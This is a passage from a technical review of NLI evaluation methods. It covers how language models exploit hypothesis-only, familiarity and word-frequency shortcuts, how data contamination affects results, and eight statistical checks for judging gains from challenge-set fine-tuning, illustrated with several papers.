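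Here $s_{\text{clean}}$ is accuracy on the intact pairs, $s_{\text{pert}}$ is accuracy on the altered ones, and $c$ is the accuracy expected from guessing. If a model falls from 90% to 70% on a test with three labels, it keeps 37 of its 57 points above chance, so $R$ is about 65. Deleting words also made some models give nearly every pair the same answer. The researchers corrected for this when they could access the models' probabilities.

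Without nouns, the seven models that answer directly kept 36% to 70% of their advantage on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Grok kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI. One explanation is that the models had memorised MNLI, which has been on the web for years. To test this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had two other language models write hypotheses for sentences published on Wikipedia after 1 September 2026. Half the prompts followed MNLI's instructions, and the other half prohibited well-known clues such as negation in contradictions.

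| Share of advantage kept | MNLI-style pairs | Pairs without the clues |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns deleted (eight models) | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Everything but nouns and verbs deleted (seven models) | 42–59% | 62–74% |

Every model kept more of its advantage on the MNLI-style pairs when the nouns were missing. The order reversed when the researchers instead deleted words such as "not" and kept the nouns and verbs. No model had seen any of these pairs, so memorisation can't explain the pattern, but clues can. However, the two groups also differ in other ways (the hypotheses without clues are longer, for example), and most pairs had only one human label.

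The experiment shows that prompted models can exploit the clues, but not that they depend on them when they can read the whole pair. Guessing "contradiction" because of a "not" is sensible when part of the input is missing. On intact pairs without the clues, the eight models scored 93% to 98%, only 1 to 5 points lower than on MNLI-style pairs. By contrast, the models in HANS's original tests almost always answered wrongly when their shortcut failed.

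#### Familiar facts

Prompted models also have a shortcut that does not come from NLI datasets. They are more likely to accept a hypothesis if they label it true when it is presented alone, whatever the premise. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with short statements about named people, places and things.

1. They asked a model whether each hypothesis was true, false or unknown, without giving a premise.
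2. They replaced the main phrase of the original premise with a random one. "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" became "George Bush resided in Texas", which does not entail that Bush is a politician from Texas.
3. They asked the model whether the new premise entailed the hypothesis, and compared its answers for hypotheses it had called true with its answers for the rest.

The models wrongly answered "entailment" about twice as often for hypotheses they had labeled true as for other hypotheses. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA-65B, 2.0 for PaLM-540B and 2.2 for GPT-3.5. A manual check found that roughly a tenth of the random premises entailed the hypothesis by accident, so these ratios are less exact. Instructing the models to ignore prior knowledge made little difference.

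Changing the names confirmed that memory was involved. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the inference remains valid if India and rice are replaced with Helsinki and apples. GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3% of the original entailments, 66.5% after McKenna and colleagues substituted rarely mentioned names, and 55.3% with common names. Common names may have lowered the score more because the training data contains more about them, and so more evidence against a claim such as "Helsinki exports apples".

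The effect on accuracy can be severe. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on pairs where familiarity favored the correct answer and 10.8 on pairs where it favored the wrong one. These pairs were deliberately difficult because the entailment held in only one direction. On the pairs from PASCAL's first competition, the difference was smaller for GPT-3.5 (84.6 against 47.5) and very small for PaLM (87.1 against 83.4).

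*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) points out that this bias comes from pretraining, whereas hypothesis-only bias comes from artefacts in the training set. The two look similar because the model neglects the premise in both cases, but LLaMA and PaLM had this one without any fine-tuning. Removing clues from SNLI or MNLI would therefore not fix it, and an ordinary hypothesis-only baseline is not designed to find it.

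McKenna and colleagues tested models from 2023 or earlier and found the same behaviour in GPT-4. In a related experiment from 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis gave five models yes-or-no biomedical questions without the passages containing the evidence, and the models kept 64% to 89% of their advantage over guessing. Current models can clearly answer from memory, which is reasonable when there is no passage to read. The experiment did not test whether they would also do so when a passage failed to support the answer.

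#### Common words

McKenna and colleagues found a second shortcut, based on how common words are. General words tend to be more common than specific ones, and entailment often runs from specific to general, as from "sprint" to "run". A model can often guess right by answering "entailment" when the hypothesis uses the more common wording. With random premises and with placeholders instead of names, the three models wrongly answered "entailment" 1.6 to 2.0 times as often when the hypothesis had the more common wording.

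*LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on NLI data makes the problem worse. The fine-tuned models relied more on word frequency than the original models did, and they did poorly on pairs where frequency pointed to the wrong answer. Because frequency is correlated with entailment, relying on it can still raise scores on ordinary tests.

Examples in a prompt can also introduce shortcuts. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) describes models picking up accidental patterns from them, such as a word that appears with only one label, or high overlap between the premise and hypothesis whenever the answer is "entailment".

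### What does "zero-shot" mean for these models?

A zero-shot test gives a model no examples of the task in the prompt. Researchers often treat the result as a measure of what the model can do without training on the task, but the model may have had such training. Developers fine-tune most chatbots on large collections of instructions and answers, and some of these collections include standard training sets. Flan-T5's, for example, contained training data for all but one of the tasks on which Gupta and colleagues prompted it. They chose Mistral 7B for their other prompting tests because its developers had reported leaving such datasets out. If the collection includes SNLI or MNLI, a "zero-shot" model may already have learned the spurious clues in them. Outsiders can't check whether most commercial models were trained on these datasets.

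Test pairs may also be in the web text used for pretraining. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes exposure to a test item's text alone from exposure to the text with its answer. The distinction matters for NLI because the premises usually come from published sources. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched pretraining data for the OLMo models and found 72% of the premises from ANLI's first round, which come from Wikipedia, and 21% of MNLI's, but at most 4% of the longer hypotheses. A model trained on a Wikipedia passage has not necessarily been trained on the hypothesis or the label, and *A Rose by Any Other Name* (2024) makes a similar argument about ANLI.

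Overlap between test pairs and pretraining data seems to have little effect on NLI scores where researchers could measure it. Madaan and colleagues trained two models from scratch, so they knew exactly what text the models had seen. Accuracy was practically the same with and without the test pairs that overlapped with that text. The comparison was unreliable for ANLI because almost every pair shared at least one run of eight tokens with the training data, leaving few pairs without overlap. In Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's experiments, accuracy was no more robust to missing words on pairs whose premise appeared in the pretraining data.

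Both checks look for exact matches, so they would miss a paraphrased or reformatted copy. In *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, Singh and Kocyigit (2024) studied 13 benchmarks and concluded that contamination may inflate scores much more than developers' reports suggest. They also concluded that it is hard to define which examples count as contaminated.

This uncertainty also affects how to interpret the drop in accuracy after fine-tuning. Stacey and colleagues concede that their models may have been trained on some of the outside test sets. If GPT-4o-mini had already learned something about ANLI's labels, that exposure explains part of its 77.0% on the first round, and some of the drop to 66.0% could be forgetting. The encoders were trained mostly on ordinary text from before ANLI existed, so they would not have had this advantage.

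## What should be checked before a gain is believed?

A challenge score can rise after extra training because of luck, because of how the researchers chose their settings, or because the model has learned a different shortcut in place of the old one. Eight checks rule out most of these explanations. Most of the checks need only a few more training runs or a more detailed breakdown of existing results.

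### Repeat the training

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on the same MNLI examples 100 times. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the random initial weights of the classifier on top of BERT. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's matched development set, but their accuracy on HANS's non-entailed pairs varied widely.

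| Non-entailed pairs | Lowest | Highest | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject and object | 0% | 66% | 17 |
| Prepositional phrases | 4% | 76% | 18 |
| Relative clauses | 9% | 67% | 14 |
| Conjunctions | 12% | 72% | 15 |
| Passives | 0% | 4% | 1 |
| All lexical overlap pairs | 5% | 55% | 12 |
| All subsequence pairs | 1% | 14% | 2 |
| All constituent pairs | 3% | 24% | 4 |

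A researcher who compares one run before a change with one run after it could see a 50-point gain on swapped subjects and objects that came only from the order of the training examples. If scores have standard deviation $\sigma$ and each average covers $n$ runs, the difference between two averages has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. For the swaps, that is 24 points with one run on each side and 7.6 points with ten. Inoculation starts from a model that is already trained, so researchers should repeat the original training as well as the fine-tuning. A model that happens to start at 0% has much more room to improve than one that starts at 66%.

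These differences reflect more than a few borderline answers. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) took the ten models that did best on the non-entailed overlap pairs and the ten that did worst. They joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another and tested the combined model on MNLI. Combinations within a group lost almost no accuracy, but combinations across groups lost significant accuracy when the join came in the last quarter of the layers. Models with the same MNLI score had evidently learned to use much the same early features in different ways.

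#### Why large test sets can still be unstable

Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, found the same problem in other models, including RoBERTa and XLNet, with ten runs of each. HANS and the numerical stress test were among the least stable sets. To find out why, they split the variance of a model's accuracy $A$ into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(A)=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i}\mathrm{Var}(C_i)+\frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{Cov}(C_i,C_j)$$

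Here $N$ is the number of test pairs, and $C_i$ is 1 if the model gets pair $i$ right and 0 if it doesn't. The first part is the variance that would remain if each answer changed independently from run to run. The second part comes from answers that change together.

| Test set | Standard deviation of BERT's accuracy, in points | If answers changed independently |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched | 0.24 | 0.18 |
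| Hard pairs from SNLI | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| HANS | 1.51 | 0.10 |
| Numerical reasoning | 3.76 | 0.33 |

Almost all the instability on HANS and the numerical test comes from groups of similar pairs that a model gets right or wrong together. Suppose a test has 1,000 pairs and a model has a 50% chance of getting each one right. If the answers are independent, the standard deviation of its score is 1.6 points. If the pairs come from ten templates and the model gets all 100 pairs from a template right or wrong together, the standard deviation is 15.8 points, the same as for a test with ten questions. Error bars based on the number of pairs can therefore be far too narrow for a test made from templates.

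### Find out how the researchers chose the settings

Liu and colleagues, who devised inoculation, tried about half a dozen learning rates on each stress test and reported the one with the best challenge score. Picking the best of several noisy results inflates the score even when all the settings are equally good. With six settings and normally distributed noise, the best result is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. Given BERT's spread on the numerical test, that would be almost 5 points. This is too little to explain the large gaps that ESIM closed, but it could explain a gain of a few points.

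Zhou and colleagues measured a related effect without training on any challenge examples. They trained BERT as usual and saved copies of it, called checkpoints, during training. They then chose a checkpoint by its accuracy on either MNLI or 80% of a challenge set, and tested it on the other 20%.

| Challenge set | Checkpoint chosen on MNLI | Checkpoint chosen on the challenge set |
|---|---|---|
| HANS | 61.6% | 64.3% |
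| Word overlap | 59.9% | 66.0% |
| Antonyms | 62.9% | 67.2% |
| Numerical reasoning | 41.1% | 48.2% |
| Hard pairs from SNLI | 80.9% | 81.0% |

Accuracy on the numerical test rose by 7 points just because the researchers chose a better moment to stop training. Holding out 20% of the pairs did not prevent this, because a program had generated those pairs in the same way as the rest. Accuracy barely improved on the Hard pairs, which people wrote.

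Whether choosing the best result is a mistake depends on the claim. Richardson and colleagues searched over random seeds as well as learning rates for BERT, so their 98% on the logic fragments comes from a favourable run. This is good evidence that BERT can learn the fragments, but weaker evidence of how much the same training would usually help. To estimate the usual benefit, researchers should choose the settings on separate data and report the average over all runs with those settings.

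### Break the score down by label

A model may improve on a challenge set by changing which answer it prefers. Accuracy on each label usually reveals this, but many papers report only overall accuracy. Merging labels makes overall accuracy harder to interpret. When researchers merge "neutral" and "contradiction" into "not entailed", a model gets full credit for answering "contradiction" when the right answer is "neutral". If the three original labels were equally common, a model that always answered "not entailed" would score 67%.

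In some challenge sets, the label is tied to the type of edit. *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that makes contrast sets, which consist of existing examples with small changes that usually alter the correct label. The program analyses a sentence with a hand-written grammar of English, changes one feature of its structure, and generates the new sentence. For example, the premise "Alice is driving a car" contradicts the hypothesis "Alice is playing piano", but if the premise becomes "Alice may be driving a car", the program's rules label the pair neutral. The rules also label a pair neutral if one sentence is about the future and the other is about the past.

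Li and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on MNLI alone and on MNLI with edited pairs added.

| Edit | MNLI alone | With edited pairs added |
|---|---|---|
| "May" added to the premise | 15.1% | 99.1% |
| Future premise, past hypothesis | 5.4% | 99.1% |
| Past premise, future hypothesis | 42.0% | 99.6% |

These gains are large, but the correct answer is always "neutral". As Li and colleagues acknowledge, the model may simply have memorised that "may" and mismatched tenses go with that label. Scores by label can't show whether it did, because there is only one label. The test would need pairs that contain "may" but are not neutral, such as the premise "Alice may be driving a car" with the hypothesis "Alice may be driving a vehicle".

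The labels are also doubtful. When three experts judged 100 of the edited pairs, they agreed with 92% of the labels the program had kept but only 76% of those it had changed. For example, the rule about tenses makes "Alice died" and "Alice will be eating" neutral, but somebody who has died will not be eating. RoBERTa matched the program's labels about 99% of the time, much more often than the experts did, so it had learned the program's rule, including some cases where people would reject the result.

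### See how far a shortcut gets on the challenge set

Researchers can train a hypothesis-only classifier on the challenge examples they use for fine-tuning. For artificial data, they should also train a premise-only classifier, since the program that generates the examples may not balance premises across the labels as MNLI does. On the monotonicity fragments of Richardson and colleagues, a small recurrent network scored 57.4% from the premise alone and 56.7% from the hypothesis alone, while always guessing the most common label would score 34.0%. The network scored 59.1% with both sentences, so nearly everything it had learned was available from either one. A score of 60% on these fragments would therefore be very little evidence that a model had learned how the two sentences relate.

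A model without pretraining is another useful baseline. In the experiment on negation, BERT without pretraining should have had little information about how the test nouns were related, yet it scored 62.3%, well above the 50% expected from guessing. Geiger and colleagues took this as a sign of artefacts in their own dataset. ESIM without pretrained word vectors scored 35.5%, which is also suspicious, because a score well below 50% may mean that the model learned a regularity from the fine-tuning pairs that favours the wrong answers in the test pairs. Both results could be partly luck, since the set of nouns was so narrow that many answers probably changed together.

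The numerical stress test showed that a few hand-written rules can be as informative as a trained baseline. But a low baseline score does not rule out shortcuts that depend on both the premise and the hypothesis.

### Test on items that differ from the training items

When pairs are split randomly between training and test sets, a model cannot succeed by remembering whole examples, but it may still succeed by remembering parts of them. Geiger and colleagues avoided a random split because a model could pass one by memorising the answer for each pair of nouns, with and without "not". Richardson and colleagues went further and replaced all the nouns and verbs in one version of their monotonicity data with words absent from training. BERT still did well on this version, so it had not just memorised facts about particular animals.

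Testing on new words is not always enough, as the experiments with unfamiliar number ranges and more complex sentences showed. The test has to vary whatever the suspected shortcut depends on. Li and colleagues tried to do this by combining edits that had appeared only separately in training. For example, they changed the tenses and also turned both sentences into the form "It is Alice who …".

| Combined edit | MNLI alone | With single edits added | Test pairs |
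|---|---|---|---|
| Future/past, "It is … who" | 6.2% | 76.1% | 259 |
| Past/future, "It is … who" | 34.4% | 87.5% | 288 |
| Future/past, passive | 6.8% | 94.9% | 59 |
| Past/future, passive | 32.8% | 98.4% | 61 |

Every combined pair is neutral, so the suspected shortcut, that mismatched tenses mean "neutral", gets all of them right. Li and colleagues conclude that the model had learned something systematic about the edits. It had certainly learned something that carried over to new sentence structures, but that could have been the shortcut. The lower scores with "It is … who" suggest that the model did not apply even this rule reliably. During training it had seen that construction only in pairs that kept their original label, which may have led it to give other answers.

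### Look for damage elsewhere

Accuracy on the original test set shows whether a model has forgotten its task, as ESIM did when it lost 31 points on SNLI while being trained on negation. Stable accuracy is less informative, because the original test may contain very few pairs that a new shortcut would affect. RoBERTa-large scored 90.0% on MNLI's matched pairs without the edited training data and 90.1% with it. "May" expressed possibility in only 0.58% of the MNLI sentences that the grammar could analyse. If that rate holds for premises, a model could mislabel every pair whose premise uses "may" this way and lose only about half a point.

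Researchers therefore need separate tests on examples where the old heuristic gives the right answer and the new shortcut would give the wrong one. The entailed half of HANS provides such a test for word overlap. Researchers also need several runs. Before any challenge training, the accuracy of the 100 BERTs on valid inferences from sentences with "and" ranged from 72% to 92%, so a ten-point drop after fine-tuning might mean little in a single run.

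### Compare with ordinary examples

Further training can change a challenge score even when the added examples are ordinary ones. Zhou and colleagues found that BERT's accuracy on the numerical test could change dramatically from one training checkpoint to the next, while its MNLI accuracy hardly moved. A fair control for inoculation would be to train the same model further on an equal number of pairs from the original training set, with the same settings and number of steps. Only the difference between the two results can be attributed to the challenge examples.

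Comparing edited examples with the same number of ordinary ones matters most for modest gains, since it would hardly change the conclusion when accuracy on an edit rises from 5% to 99%. Li and colleagues added roughly 35,000 edited pairs to MNLI, including some with the "It is … who" construction, which keeps the original label. Accuracy on that construction rose from 85.2% to 89.8%, but they did not compare the edited pairs with the same number of ordinary ones. For the human-edited SNLI pairs, that comparison removed the apparent advantage on MNLI.

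### Use several outside test sets

Success on one outside test does not guarantee success on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned seven language models of 2.7 to 32 billion parameters on at most 128 pairs from SNLI or MNLI, then tested each model on seven other datasets. The table shows average accuracy over three runs for the largest model in each of the two families, after training on SNLI. PAWS consists of pairs of sentences that share most of their words but may differ in meaning. Every test here has two labels, so guessing would score 50%, and the figures are not comparable with scores on three-label tests.

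| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

Testing only on SciTail would suggest that OPT generalises much better than OLMo2, while testing only on PAWS would suggest the opposite.

Boglioni and colleagues then asked whether a model that does unusually well on one outside test also does unusually well on another. A plain correlation can't answer this, since most scores rise as a model learns the task. They therefore removed the part of each outside score that accuracy on the original task could predict:

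1. At many checkpoints $t$ during fine-tuning, they recorded the model's accuracy on the original task, $s_t^{\text{ind}}$, and on each outside dataset $d$, $s_t^{d}$.
2. For each outside dataset, they fitted a curve $f^{d}$ that predicts the outside score from the original one.
3. They subtracted the prediction from the actual score, which leaves a residual: $e_t^{d}=s_t^{d}-f^{d}(s_t^{\text{ind}})$.
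4. They correlated the residuals for two outside datasets, which gives the partial correlation $\rho^{d_1,d_2}=\mathrm{corr}(e^{d_1},e^{d_2})$.

Suppose the curves predict 60% on HANS and 55% on ANLI at some checkpoint, and the model scores 64% and 52%. The residuals are +4 and −3 points. If the two residuals have opposite signs at most checkpoints, the partial correlation is negative, meaning the model tends to do worse than expected on ANLI when it does better than expected on HANS.

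The partial correlations followed no stable pattern. The same two datasets could correlate positively for one model and negatively for another, and the correlations did not get stronger in larger models. Some of this inconsistency may be noise, because results from so few training examples vary a lot. OLMo2 32B trained on MNLI had an average accuracy of 81.8% (±24.8 points) on SNLI over the three runs.

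Zhou and colleagues found that as BERT trained, its scores on SNLI and the two halves of MNLI had correlations above 0.95 with one another, but low correlations with its scores on most challenge sets. A gain on MNLI after training on SNLI is therefore poor evidence of a gain on the HANS challenge set. The best protection is to choose several outside tests in advance and report all the results.

### Failures can mislead too

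A model may also fail after fine-tuning because the examples didn't contain what it needed to learn. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) argue in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* that a test is fair only if the training data determine the right answers. They define fairness for tasks whose answers are computed through a series of small operations, each using the results of earlier ones. In a fair training set, every operation appears with every input it can receive.

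Their simplest example uses statements of the form "if A then B", where A and B are each true or false. The statement is false only when A is true and B is false. B is preceded by either "not", which reverses its value, or "same", which leaves it unchanged. This gives eight possible statements, which they divide as follows.

| Training | Result | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| if true then same false | false | if true then not true | false |
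| if true then not false | true | if true then same true | true |
| if false then not true | true | if false then not false | true |
| if false then same true | true | if false then same false | true |

The four training statements show "not" and "same" with both possible values, and "if … then" with all four combinations. A model that sees the result of each operation can work out the other four. Without "if false then not true", no training example would show what "not" does to a true statement. The model would have to guess, and a wrong guess would not reveal a weakness in it. The paper shows that two earlier tests of neural networks were unfair in this sense because they left out whole patterns of reasoning.

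In the same study, Geiger and colleagues built a fair but difficult NLI dataset from artificial sentences. For example, the premise "Every tall kid happily kicks every rock" entails the hypothesis "No tall kid does not kick some large rock". They trained models on 500,000 pairs, along with the correct relations between the parts of the sentences. Four standard networks averaged between 47% and 54% on new pairs, compared with 33% for guessing, and larger versions did no better. Two networks that combined the premise and hypothesis step by step, following their grammar, averaged 80% and 90%. The training data were sufficient, so the standard networks' failure points to their design.

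Nobody can list all the operations in ordinary English, so this definition does not apply directly to SNLI or MNLI. The networks also had no pretraining, whereas BERT may have learned a missing operation from other text. But researchers can still check whether a simpler rule would fit every fine-tuning example. In the earlier failures on cancelling negations and on passives, a wrong rule fit the relevant examples, so those failures are better evidence about the data than about the models.

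Poor settings and bad luck can also cause failures. Richardson and colleagues found that all their models were sensitive to the learning rate. If the same type of model succeeds when trained on the challenge data alone but fails after fine-tuning, the problem is probably the fine-tuning procedure or interference from the original task. Repeated runs help identify failures caused by bad luck. The best of the 100 BERTs got two thirds of the pairs testing subjects and objects right, but a researcher who had trained only the worst would have reported that BERT cannot learn from MNLI to tell subjects from objects.

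### The checks applied to a recent result

In *From Superficial Patterns to Semantic Understanding*, Petrov (2025) trained ELECTRA-small, a model with 14 million parameters, on SNLI. It scored 89.8% on the SNLI test set but 74.9% on a contrast set made with Li and colleagues' program. Petrov then fine-tuned it on 20% of the contrast set's 14,363 examples, or about 2,870, and tested it on the other 80%. Accuracy on the contrast set rose to 90.7%, while accuracy on SNLI fell to 89.3%. (The paper gives the contrast-set gain as 16.8 points, but the difference between the reported scores is 15.8.) Most of the improvement came from the first 1,500 examples.

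This is a clear success by the standards of inoculation, because the whole gap closed and the model lost only half a point on its original task.

| Check | Reported | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated training | one score for each test | the spread over several runs |
| Choice of settings | accuracy with different numbers of fine-tuning examples | how Petrov chose the final model |
| Labels | a warning that the method assumes balanced labels | label counts and accuracy for each label |
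| Shortcut baselines | none | hypothesis-only and premise-only scores |
| Different test items | a 20/80 split of one dataset | new kinds of edit, and whether versions of one sentence fall on both sides |
| Damage elsewhere | SNLI accuracy | pairs where the old heuristics work or a new one would fail |
| Ordinary control | none | the same fine-tuning with ordinary SNLI pairs |
| Outside tests | none | MNLI, HANS and others |

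A gain of almost 16 points is unlikely to be luck, since even scores on the numerical stress test varied much less than that between runs of BERT. What the model learned is far less certain. Petrov describes the set as containing only examples whose label had changed. In Li and colleagues' experiments, every such example became neutral, and a model could get a perfect score on a set like that by always answering "neutral".

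Petrov's set may be different. Some of the paper's examples have other labels, and Petrov mentions edits with synonyms and antonyms, which Li and colleagues don't list among their transformations. ELECTRA-small's starting score of 74.9% is also much higher than the 5% to 42% that RoBERTa-large scored on Li and colleagues' label-changing edits. One example, which pairs friends hiking up "a rocky mountain trail" with people hiking on "a forest trail", is labeled a contradiction, though a mountain trail can run through a forest. Without a count of the labels and the kinds of edit, readers can't tell how high a simple rule would score.

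Petrov also classified 20 errors from before fine-tuning and 20 from after it. The number attributed to word overlap fell from seven (35%) to two (10%), which Petrov reads as a sign that the model relied less on superficial patterns. But a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in eight. The percentages for the different types of error before fine-tuning also add up to 105%.

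The experiment shows that a small model can adapt to one program's edits without forgetting SNLI. The title's claim of "semantic understanding" needs evidence from examples the program did not make, such as those in MNLI and HANS. Testing the fine-tuned model on these datasets would require no further training.
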